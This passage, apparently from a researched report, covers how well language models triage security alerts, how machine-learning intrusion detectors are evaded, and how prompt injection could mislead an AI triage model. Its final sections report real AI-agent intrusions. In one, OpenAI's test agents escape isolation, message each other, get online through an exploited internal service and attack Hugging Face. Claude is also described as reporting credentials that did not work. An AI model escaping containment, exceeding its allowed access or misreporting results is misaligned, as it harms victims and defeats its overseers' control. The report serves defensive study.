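| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, using each result to choose the next | 116 of 225 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 of 225 (54.2%) |
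| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates and decides, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 158 of 225 (70.2%) |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks and cost the least, about 1.6 cents an alert. Chain-of-Verification missed the most and cost nearly seven times as much.

GPT-4.1 also escalated alerts very sparingly. Direct-Prompt's published scores imply that it wrongly escalated only about one of the 1,022 benign alerts. Most teams would accept a few dozen more false alarms to catch some of the 91 alerts it missed. The miss rate therefore partly reflects how much evidence the model required before escalating, and doesn't show the best GPT-4.1 can do. In a more elaborate workflow that the same researchers designed afterwards, its miss rate was 3.1%.

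There are two reasons not to read these figures as the miss rate of a typical SOC. All 225 attack alerts came from one campaign, and even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 of them, so an analyst would have learned of the attack. The sample was also oddly easy to triage in hindsight. Two of Wazuh's rules for web-server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones, so a filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. It would do badly on a network where faulty software sends malformed requests all day, but an analyst who had spent a week on this network might well have noticed the pattern.

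### Why the model closed attacks

ALERT-BENCH keeps a transcript of every search and its result, and these transcripts show that the model had often found nothing before it wrongly closed an alert. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts (69 of 70) when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% (47 of 155) when at least one did. After empty searches, three of the other approaches closed at least 88% of attack alerts, and Direct-Prompt closed 80%.

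If an analyst searches for other activity from the Singapore address and finds none, that is mildly reassuring, provided the search covered the right logs and hours. None of the five approaches checked whether its searches had covered enough. Across all five, 1,148 closures came after only empty searches, and 211 of these (18.4%) were wrong. Attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, so finding nothing barely changed the odds that an alert was an attack. Because most alerts are benign, most of these closures were right, and a team could easily miss the problem.

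Empty searches account for only about a third of the 602 wrong closures, though. In the other 391, the model retrieved at least one record and still closed the alert. The link between empty searches and wrong closures is also only a correlation, since an attack that leaves few traces may look less suspicious for other reasons. One comparison does suggest that the searching itself mattered. On the 120 attack alerts where both methods retrieved records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because its searches more often found no records.

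Asking the model to review its own decisions made them less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but reversed 132. Self-Refine's errors were mostly false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65, while the number of attack alerts it caught barely changed. Chain-of-Verification dismissed real attacks that it had caught before the review, so its catches fell from 121 to 67 and its miss rate rose from 46% to 70%.

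An analyst's second look is useful when it involves opening another log, but in 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals the model had only reread the same evidence and retrieved no new records.

The model also did no more work before closing an alert than before escalating one. A careful investigator would do more before closing, since a closed alert may not be reviewed again. In ALERT-BENCH, the average number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and in four of the five approaches fewer searches returned results before a closure than before an escalation. Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 productive searches before closing and 2.55 before escalating. This partly reflects the empty-search problem. But none of the five designs required a fuller investigation before closing, and the people who write a model's instructions could add that requirement.

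### How many attacks disappear

ALERT-BENCH counts alerts, so it doesn't show how many whole attacks a triage model loses. To measure that, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) follows each attack in a simulation from its first event to the analyst's queue. Canale modelled the environment on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. It has 200 people, 343 devices and 35 log sources, which together produce about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, such as a stolen login session or an insider abusing emergency access, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and urgent repairs.

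The detectors combine weak signals about the same person or machine into a risk score and raise an alert when the score gets high enough. A language model then receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and facts about the people and devices involved. If the model answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the alert closes.

In the baseline run, where nobody tried to mislead the model, the simulation produced 73 attacks over a day and a half, and the detectors found 39 of them. Canale tested two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the much stronger Gemini 4.

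| | No model | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Attack alerts closed | – | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 |
| Detected attacks lost | – | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 |
| Share of all 73 attacks that reached an analyst | 53% | 30% | 37% |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed between 31% and 44% of the attacks that the detectors had found.

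Canale counts lost attack cases separately from closed attack alerts. Gemini 4 closed 36% of the attack alerts and lost 31% of the attacks. These rates are probably close because there were only about one and a half alerts per attack, whereas a single campaign in ALERT-BENCH produced 225. An alert-level miss rate is therefore a fair guide to how many attacks a team will lose when each triggers few alerts, but it overstates the danger from attacks that trigger many.

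Gemini 4 shortened the queues by removing about 44 false alarms over the day and a half, but it also lost 12 attacks, or about one for every four false alarms removed. No security team would accept that ratio, but it depends on an attack rate that no team faces, 49 a day on 200 people. If attacks were a thousand times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, the model would remove several thousand false alarms for each attack it lost, though it would still lose 31% of the attacks the detectors found.

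None of the models' answers cited an event that wasn't in the material they received, so invented evidence did not cause their errors. When Canale withheld local context about people and devices, the share of attacks that flash-lite passed to analysts fell from 30% to 21%, with no reduction in false alarms. Letting Gemini 4 investigate with tools cut the lost attacks from 12 to 9 but raised false alarms from 3.3 to 9.3 a day.

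The models' stated confidence was not much help. Canale measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and the two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18. This is worrying for any workflow that closes an alert because the model's stated confidence is high, as the example in Google's guide does.

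Canale trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on past alerts, leaving ten attack types out of the training data. The trained model wrongly closed 11% of attack alerts of the familiar types and 36% of the unfamiliar ones. Canale then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions, and the error rates rose in all six runs, to 14–34% for familiar types and 43–86% for unfamiliar ones.

The points system may explain why. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for sending it to an analyst. It lost 1 point for closing an attack and earned half a point for sending one to an analyst. For an alert with probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns (1 − *p*) − *p* points on average, and sending it on earns 0.5*p*. Closing earns more whenever *p* is below 0.4, so this reward favours closing an alert with a one-in-three chance of being an attack. Canale presents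 this explanation as a hypothesis and could not test it directly. A second pass of ordinary training on the labelled alerts worked much better than reinforcement learning, reducing wrong closures to 2% and 13%.

All of these results come from a simulated environment in which one person wrote the attacks, the detectors and the harmless activity. Its logs are more complete than those of most real organisations. The baseline had only 39 detected attacks, so by chance alone Gemini 4's underlying loss rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 46%. I expect the qualitative finding to carry over, which is that a model can clear nearly all the false alarms and still lose a large share of the attacks.

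### When the evidence comes with the alert

Models do far better when a test includes the right evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, a benchmark that includes 135 triage tasks. In each task, the model receives an alert, a recording of network traffic and tools for examining the recording, which it uses to judge whether the alert is real.

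| Model | Real alerts recognised | False alerts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54 of 55 | 73 of 80 |
| GPT-5 | 52 of 55 | 80 of 80 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 of 55 | 68 of 80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 of 55 | 46 of 80 |

GPT-5's perfect score on 80 false alerts doesn't show that its false-alarm rate would be low enough for a large SOC. A model that wrongly escalates 3.7% of benign alerts would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 80 right. In the earlier example of a SOC with 100,000 alerts a day, that rate would mean about 3,700 false alarms a day.

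SIABench also contains 25 complete incidents, in which the model answers a series of questions about what the attacker did. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, correctly answering about 82% of the questions in an average incident, but it got every answer right in only eight of the 25. Judging an alert with the relevant traffic attached is evidently much easier than working out a whole attack.

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested the effect of the workflow more directly. The study paired an invented, vague alert, "Suspicious behaviour", with half an hour of web-server logs that contained either an attack or only normal activity. Four small or older models judged each case 100 times, answering "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain".

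In the baseline, the models saw only the alert and a brief statistical summary of the network logs. In the full workflow, a model chose searches from a short menu and could add one of its own, then summarised the results in a second call, and in a third either gave a verdict or requested another round. The share of attack runs that the models called malicious rose from 0% in the baseline to an average of 93% in the full workflow.

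The jump is less dramatic for a team that wants to know which attacks would be closed. The paper's text describes the baseline failures as "benign" verdicts, but its results show that about two-thirds were "uncertain", and those would go to an analyst. Counting only "benign" verdicts as closures gives this comparison, averaged over the four models:

| | Baseline | Workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Attack runs closed | 34% | 2% |
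| Benign runs closed | 44% | 57% |

That is still a large improvement. But GPT-5-mini, which recognised the attack every time with the workflow, also answered "uncertain" in every benign run, so using it as a filter would not have reduced the analysts' workload.

Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* credits the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model. The experiment can't show that, because the workflow also gave the models evidence that the baseline lacked. The strongest clue, 286 failed logins to one account, was missing from the summary of network logs. The model was also instructed to look for repeated login failures and website attacks, which is what the logs contained. Running one attack 100 times measures how consistently a model handles that attack, but not how it would handle others.

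### Comparison with simpler classifiers

Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, compared eight language models with three older machine-learning methods on 178 alerts from a small laboratory network. Simulated attacks produced 104 of the alerts, and the other 74 were false alarms. The language models received each alert alone, with only a short instruction and no surrounding logs.

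| Model | Attack alerts missed | False alarms wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 3.9% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 6.7% | 33.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 10.6% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.8% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 44.2% | 10.8% |

In this study, the linear support vector machine had the highest F1 score, a measure that combines recall and precision, at 89.6%. The method is decades old, and here it learned which words in an alert pointed to an attack. The best language model, GPT-4.5 Preview, scored 85.8% and cost about 12 cents an alert.

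The comparison somewhat favoured the older methods. They trained on four-fifths of the labelled alerts and were tested on the rest, so they could learn patterns specific to this laboratory, while the language models were given no examples. Most of the attack alerts came from one testing toolkit, and its vocabulary may have made them easy to spot. A real SOC would also struggle to assemble a hundred labelled attacks to train on. Still, a team that has many labelled alerts should try the older methods, which are cheaper, before paying for a language model.

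The language models were worse at ranking alerts by urgency. GPT-4.1 put 53% of the high-priority and critical alerts in a lower category. Olmo 3 rated all of them high or critical, but it also gave those ratings to 83% of the less serious alerts. These figures measure agreement with the detection software's built-in severity levels, which are not always a good guide to which alerts matter.

### Why the results differ

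Two of these studies tested the same version of GPT-4.1. On the laboratory alerts, it missed 30% of attacks and wrongly flagged 30% of false alarms. In ALERT-BENCH, where it appears as Direct-Prompt, it missed 40% and wrongly escalated about 0.1%. A miss rate therefore depends on the model, its instructions, its evidence and the alerts it receives, and changing any of these can change the rate substantially.

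Precision and accuracy also depend on the mix of attacks and benign alerts in the test set. Attacks made up 58% of the laboratory set, so a program that called everything an attack would have been 58% accurate. Olmo 3, which came close to doing that, was 60% accurate. A different mix can make both measures look much better or worse even if the model misses the same share of attacks. Test sets with many attacks also tend to have too few benign alerts to measure the very low false-positive rates that a busy SOC needs.

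Newer models are clearly better at triage. On SIABench, GPT-5 made three mistakes in 135 tasks and GPT-4o-mini made 42. GPT-4.1 was 18 months old when the ALERT-BENCH study appeared, so a current model would probably miss fewer attacks in the same test. But Gemini 4, a current model in November 2026, still lost 12 of 39 attacks in Canale's test, which is a reason not to assume the problem is gone. Canale ran it at a low reasoning setting, and it might have done better at a higher one.

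Vendors often summarise triage performance with a single accuracy figure. CrowdStrike, for example, advertises that its Charlotte AI triage agent prioritises alerts with more than 98% accuracy. In a queue of 100,000 alerts, ten of them from attacks, an agent with 98% accuracy would make 2,000 mistakes, which could include all ten attack alerts. At its ALERT-BENCH error rates, Direct-Prompt would be about 99.9% accurate on that queue but would still close four of the ten attack alerts.

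Independent checks are scarce. Ndichu and colleagues describe a 2023 trial in which 149 novice analysts were 7% more accurate with Microsoft's Security Copilot, but they note that Microsoft was evaluating its own product and nobody had independently replicated the result. Few customers could check a vendor's miss rate against their own history, because successful attacks are so rare. The Illinois centre's 14.4 million alerts from late 2020 to mid-2022 included only three, and a model that misses a third of attacks would still have about a 30% chance of catching all three.

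## What research on evading machine-learning intrusion detectors has shown

The miss rates above come from tests in which nobody tried to fool the model. Security researchers began studying deliberate evasion in the 1990s, and they had spent about two decades attacking machine-learning detectors, which are trained on past activity, by the time language models arrived. An attacker who knows such a detector well can often evade it. Researchers disagree about how much SOCs should worry about this, because many published attacks assume access that few attackers have, or alter the numbers in a dataset rather than real traffic.

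### Two early results

A network monitor sees copies of passing packets and must reconstruct the message that the receiving computer will read. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998), Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham pointed out that computers handle odd packets, such as overlapping ones, differently. An attacker can therefore send traffic that looks harmless when the monitor reassembles it but becomes an attack when the target does. Ptacek and Newsham tested four commercial products and found they could mislead all of them.

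Better attack signatures would not have helped, because the monitor was checking the wrong message. To check the right one, it needed information about how each machine on its network handles odd packets. That information is specific to the network, like the information an analyst needs to dismiss an alert triggered by harmless activity.

David Wagner and Paolo Soto's *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) examined a detector that monitors a single computer. The detector learned which short sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) a program normally makes, and raised an alarm at unfamiliar ones. Wagner and Soto padded a known attack on a file-transfer server with calls that had no effect, until every short sequence in the attack matched one the detector had learned. The detector also ignored the details of each call, such as which file the program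 opened, so harmful calls could pass for ordinary ones.

Attackers can also make themselves harder to detect by doing less. In one of his simulated experiments, Canale ran attacks at a tenth of their normal intensity, with fewer events, smaller data transfers and slower approvals. A learned detector of unusual hourly activity found 14% of them, compared with 36% in the main runs. The detection rate fell from 73% to 44% for fixed signatures, and from 76% to 64% for a method that combines evidence from linked accounts and machines. Canale did not tailor these attacks to any detector. Quieter attacks take longer, however, since an intruder who copies a tenth as much data an hour needs ten times as long to steal it all.

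### Evasion as an optimisation problem

The attacker's task is to find the cheapest change that makes the detector accept the attack while the attack still works:

minimise *c*(*T*), subject to *h*(*φ*(*T*(*z*))) < 0 and *T*(*z*) obeying Γ

- *z* is the original attack, such as a malicious app or network connection.
- *T* is a change the attacker makes, and *T*(*z*) is the altered attack.
- *φ* turns the altered attack into features, the numbers the detector works with. One feature might be 1 if an app asks to read text messages and 0 if it doesn't.
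- *h* is the detector's score for those numbers. A positive score means malicious and a negative one means benign.
- *c* is the cost of the change to the attacker, for example in hours of work, failed attempts or stolen data given up.
- Γ (gamma) is the set of rules that any real attack has to obey.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, sort the rules in Γ into four kinds. The attacker must be able to make the change, the attack must still do its job, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any automatic clean-up before detection, such as a tool that strips unused code. Their formula minimises the detector's score instead of the cost, which suits an attacker who wants a margin of safety.

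These rules make evasion harder because adding one feature to an app tends to add others. Suppose a detector gives a malicious app a score of 2.0, and a feature common in harmless apps lowers the score by 2.5 (the numbers are invented). That feature alone would bring the score to −0.5, and the app would pass. But the code that carries the feature also needs a software library that raises the score by 0.8. The real score is 0.3, and the detector still flags the app. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned additions side-effect features. An attacker usually can't calculate them in advance and has to search by trial and error.

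### Changing numbers and changing attacks

Many studies directly change the feature values of a recorded attack and check whether the detector still raises an alarm, without building a real attack that has those values. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real evasive attack can exist only if some permitted change to the values fools the detector, so if no such change exists, the defender is safe from evasion. But finding such a change doesn't show that a real attack could produce the new values. That would follow only if the attacker could set every feature at will, as with the pixels of an image. In general, feature values can't be turned back into a program that does the same job.

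Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, show both the appeal and the weakness of the shortcut. They trained two detectors on flow records, which summarise a network connection in numbers such as bytes sent and packets received. The detectors were XGBoost, a widely used method built from decision trees, and RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that read the same numbers written out as text. Atif and Ali then moved the numbers of 15,000 attack flows part of the way towards the average harmless flow. If *x* is the original flow, *μ* the harmless average and *ε* the fraction of the distance moved, the altered flow is (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εμ*. They excluded obviously impossible values, such as negative byte counts.

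The miss rates below follow from their published scores:

| Distance moved towards the harmless average | Attacks XGBoost missed | Attacks RoBERTa missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 20% | 55% | 6% |
| 40% | 30% | 19% |
| 70% | 51% | 13% |

XGBoost detected unmodified attacks almost perfectly but missed more than half of them after a modest change. Larger changes did not always help the attacker, probably because a decision tree's classification can flip when a feature value crosses a threshold in either direction.

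Nobody generated traffic that produced these numbers, and Atif and Ali don't claim that anyone could. At 100%, every adjustable number matches the average for harmless traffic, so little of the attack is left to detect. XGBoost classified that flow as harmless, but RoBERTa still classified it as an attack. This suggests that some of RoBERTa's apparent robustness came from detecting unnatural combinations of numbers, which real attack traffic might not contain.

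Recent papers often acknowledge that changes to a detector's input features may not be achievable in real traffic. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, changes network features without checking whether any traffic could produce them, and so treats the results as evidence of a weakness in the model rather than of a usable attack. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on intrusion detection for industrial devices, concludes that success rates measured on features systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve.

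Pierazzi and colleagues also attacked a malware detector with real programs. They collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious, and trained DREBIN, a detector that adds up weights for features it finds in an app, such as permissions, web addresses and other components. They then copied code from harmless apps into malware. The copied code never ran, but DREBIN still counted its features. The altered apps installed and started on a simulated phone. Excluding apps that crashed the researchers' code-analysis tool, every altered app evaded the detector. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds.

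The researchers repeated the attack on Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN hardened against evasion. Sec-SVM spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it. The evasion rate was again 100%. Changing more features took little extra effort, because each piece of borrowed code brought many features with it. Counting altered features would have made the defence look stronger than it was, so an evaluation that tests only feature values can also understate a threat. Hardening also lowered the detection rate before any attack, from 90% of the malware in the test set to 69%.

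### What the attacker has to know

Pierazzi and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the training data, the features, the learning method and the learned weights. This is a sensible way to test a defence, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret leaks, but most attackers know less than this.

Attackers with full knowledge of a detector can still fail to evade it. Canale took 1,000 malicious Windows files that had been correctly detected by MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and used the model's internals to choose bytes to add that would lower each file's score. Adding one kilobyte let 2.6% of the files evade detection, and adding ten kilobytes let 16.8% evade it.

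An attacker may instead see only the detector's scores. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016), Xu, Qi and Evans used a program that made random changes to 500 malicious PDF files, kept the variants that scored as less suspicious, and checked that they still behaved maliciously. It eventually found evasive variants of all 500 files for each of two detectors, PDFrate and Hidost. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017), Dang, Huang and Chang also achieved a 100% evasion rate against both detectors, using only the detector's "accept" or "reject" verdict on each attempt. Hiding the scores is therefore a weak defence if an attacker can keep submitting files.

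An attacker with no access to the detector has to guess or practise on a substitute. Guessing worked badly against MalConv, where random padding hid none of Canale's 1,000 files and padding taken from harmless files hid at most 1%. To practise, the attacker trains its own detector, learns to evade it, and hopes that the real one has the same weaknesses. Attacks on network detectors are further limited because the attacker can alter only outgoing packets, and only as it sends them. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack by Tan and colleagues that works under this limit. The attack predicts what the connection will look like to the detector and chooses its alterations accordingly. It evaded most of the detectors tested at least 64.2% of the time. Attacks that don't query the target usually still need training data that resembles the victim's own network.

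| What the attacker knows | Detector and data | Attacks that evaded it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (Pierazzi and colleagues) | DREBIN and Sec-SVM, Android apps | 100% |
| Everything (Canale) | MalConv, Windows programs | 2.6% to 16.8% |
| Scores (Xu and colleagues) | PDFrate and Hidost, PDF files | 100% |
| Verdicts (Dang and colleagues) | PDFrate and Hidost, PDF files | 100% |
| Nothing about the detector (Canale) | MalConv, Windows programs | 0% to 1% |
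| Average harmless traffic (Atif and Ali) | XGBoost, network flows | Up to 55%, on numbers only |

The two MalConv rows clearly show that knowing more about a given detector helps an attacker evade it. But knowledge explains less across the whole table, since an attacker that saw only verdicts beat the PDF detectors every time, while one with full access to MalConv mostly failed. The PDF attackers could rearrange the whole file and retry without limit, whereas Canale's padding left every original byte in place for MalConv to analyze. How freely an attacker can change the evidence, and how many attempts it gets, may matter more than whether it has seen the model.

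Evasion has continued to work in recent studies that place tighter limits on the attacker. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) reports an attack that evades detectors for household and industrial devices with high probability, without access to the model's internals and while preserving the underlying attack. It also adds a separate check that detects most of the altered traffic. An attacker who knew about this check would try to evade both it and the detector, so the check's success should count for little until someone has tested it against such an attacker.

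### The sceptics' case

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made an early and influential case for caution about learned detectors in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its training examples, whereas intrusion detection must handle new attacks, errors with serious consequences and networks that differ enormously. They also doubted that evasion was the most pressing problem, since most attackers have no reason to devote the time and expertise needed to exploit the quirks of one learned detector.

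Flawed datasets are a large part of the problem. Atif and Ali trained detectors on a public dataset in which different machines generated the harmless traffic and the attacks. Every packet has a "time to live" counter whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system, so a detector can score almost perfectly by learning which machine sent the traffic. When they removed only the counter, XGBoost still scored 0.997 out of 1 on the original network, but it missed 97% of attacks on a second one. After they removed seven more suspect features, it missed 13% there, while its score on the original network barely changed, so the usual test on data from the same network did not reveal the failure.

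This also undermines evasion studies. If a detector has learned to recognise a laboratory machine rather than the attack, an attacker can evade it by using a different computer, and the measured evasion rate does not show how well an attack can be disguised.

Canale found a similar problem in malware detection. In the training data for Macs, 65% of the malicious programs were in a format that runs on two types of processor, and none of the harmless ones were. A simple classifier learned the format and ranked a malicious file above a harmless one 99.9% of the time. In the newest two weeks of data, only 17% of the malware used the format, and the classifier ranked files correctly just 54% of the time, little better than chance, without anyone attacking it.

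Such mistakes are common in published work. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls, including biased samples and unrealistic threat models, and found at least three in every paper.

A second objection, raised in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), is that a real attacker can't see inside a deployed network detector or query it. The paper describes changes made without any knowledge of the model as more practical. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that a detector is even harder to attack if its model changes over time.

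The most quoted objection to this research is about attackers' motives. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers subvert learned systems with simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to defences against mathematical ones. (A gradient shows how to change each input to lower a detector's score fastest.) Their evidence includes three case studies, one of them on 100 evasive phishing pages. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed documented "real-world" attacks on machine learning and found that some were carried out by academics with no malicious purpose, and that others would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.

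The sceptics are right about most of the published success rates, but their argument about what real attackers do is less reassuring. Defenders can count only the evasions they discover, and a good one leaves no alert, so a lack of known cases is limited evidence that evasion is rare. Attackers' lack of access to gradients is also only limited reassurance. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best, which is roughly how Xu and colleagues beat the PDF detectors. And if simple tactics are enough to defeat a detector, its owner is worse off than if attackers needed difficult ones.

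### What carries over to a model that reads text

Ptacek and Newsham's problem applies almost unchanged to triage models. A triage model works from a selection of records, which can differ from what happened on the network. Canale's models, for instance, received at most 25 of the events behind an alert. If the event that reveals the attack is the 26th, a more capable model given the same 25 would still lack it.

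The rules in Γ also carry over, and they are the defender's main advantage. Whatever intruders write in the records, they still have to log in to a stolen account from somewhere and move stolen data out. A verdict based on facts like these is hard to manipulate, whereas one based on a program's name or a stated reason for access is easy to manipulate because the intruder chooses both.

The lessons about testing also apply to AI triage, but studies of it have not absorbed them well. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for alert screening and found persistent gaps in robustness against adversaries. A robustness test also has to include harmless activity. When Atif and Ali moved RoBERTa to a second network, it caught 87% of the attacks but also flagged 78% of the harmless traffic. A triage model that escalated every alert would resist every deception but save no work. Grosse,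 Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, add that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is one part of a larger system. A triage model's errors matter less if another route can still bring the attack to an analyst.

The biggest difference between text and network traffic or programs is how hard it is to turn a desired input into a real one. This difficulty is the sceptics' best argument about traffic and programs, but it mostly disappears with text. Pierazzi and colleagues compared attacks across several fields and listed no side-effect features for the text attack they examined. An attacker who wants a certain sentence in a free-text field can write it with almost no effort and without breaking the attack. A language model, unlike XGBoost, can also interpret a claim that an administrator approved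 a download, so an attacker can try false explanations and prompt injection.

The argument that attackers lack access to the detector is also weaker for language-model monitors. A company's own network classifier is usually private, and an attacker would struggle to build a good copy. But many triage products run on language models that anyone can rent, and over a third of the SOCs in Crowley's survey used a vendor's AI product without customising it. An attacker could practise on the same underlying model, or even buy the product, without the victim seeing the failed attempts. The attacker would still lack the victim's local records and any private instructions, so an attack that worked in rehearsal might fail against the real SOC.

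Atif and Ali's table does not show that language models are naturally harder to evade. They trained RoBERTa only once, the model is tiny by current standards, and its input was numbers written as text, with no field where an attacker could write a sentence.

The argument about motive depends on how much effort it takes to search for weaknesses. The attackers that Apruzzese and colleagues described in 2022 were mostly people, who would spend days of tedious work on hundreds of failed variants. An AI agent that can write and test variants unattended needs mainly computing time. It would still try simple tactics first, but it would have less reason to stop if they all failed.

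## What AI attackers have done in practice

AI agents have done most of the work in several real intrusions since 2025. They attacked many targets at once, retried after failures and rebuilt tools that security software had detected. But no attacker in the incidents below is known to have fooled a language model that was triaging alerts, so the evidence for that threat still comes from experiments.

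### Spies and criminals

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model, Claude, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing defences, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude scanned networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data.

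Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as exploiting a weakness or taking data out. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At its busiest, the operation made several requests a second. Claude also claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

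Anthropic noticed the campaign through activity on its own service, then spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began or whether any victim had noticed it, so we can learn little from the case about how well SOCs detect such attacks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. People stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can write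 them, but it gives no figures for how long a rebuild took.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. In another intrusion, their AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering more than 40 companies, in about 34 hours.

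A Chinese-speaking group used AI agents to search for flaws in security products and tested the resulting attacks on laboratory copies of the products until the attacks worked. A Russian-speaking criminal obtained credentials from an AI vendor's automated testing system by using prompt injection, which means placing text in data so that a language model treats it as an instruction. The same criminal then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days.

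According to Anthropic, none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. People still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to profit, and in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step. The main change was that one person or a small team could do work that used to need many skilled people.

Anthropic's account is limited because the company sees what attackers ask Claude to do but not what appears in the victims' alert queues. The account has some outside support, such as Microsoft's own July 2026 report on how the Russian group delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi. But little is known about how the victims' detectors and triage performed in these cases.

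### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, describes a large attack on its own systems in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). AI agents ran the intrusion from start to finish. They got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several groups of internal servers.

The attack involved about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July 2026, and the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to Hugging Face's later timeline as summarised by Hatagale for the security firm SecureLayer7. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents went from a first foothold to complete control of some servers in 4 hours and 53 minutes. About two-thirds of the actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday, based on daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline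 of the intrusion*.

Hugging Face used a language model to triage its telemetry, and says that correlating those signals revealed the attack. This was a success for the kind of system that performed unevenly in the tests described earlier. However, the company announced the intrusion on Thursday 16 July and said it had detected it "earlier this week", which suggests that the company discovered the attack around the time it ended. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

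The disclosure doesn't include the triage model's miss rate or the time before a person reviewed the first useful signal. There is also no evidence that the agents tried to deceive the model, although investigators had to separate real damage from decoy activity.

AI also sped up the investigation, which took hours instead of days. The first commercial models that Hugging Face tried refused to analyse the logs because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company used an open model on its own servers. A SOC that relies on a hosted model should check before an emergency whether the model will analyse such logs.

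### Agents that the companies ran themselves

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents that had attacked Hugging Face from outside were its own. They had been running on OpenAI's network, and OpenAI had failed to control them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a test in which they had to exploit software to find hidden answers. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they exchanged messages and got online by exploiting flaws they found in an internal service for software packages. They attacked Hugging Face while looking for solutions to the test.

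An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May. On 4 July the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. The security team opened an incident the next day, but the leaders handling it did not know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day the rebuild finished.

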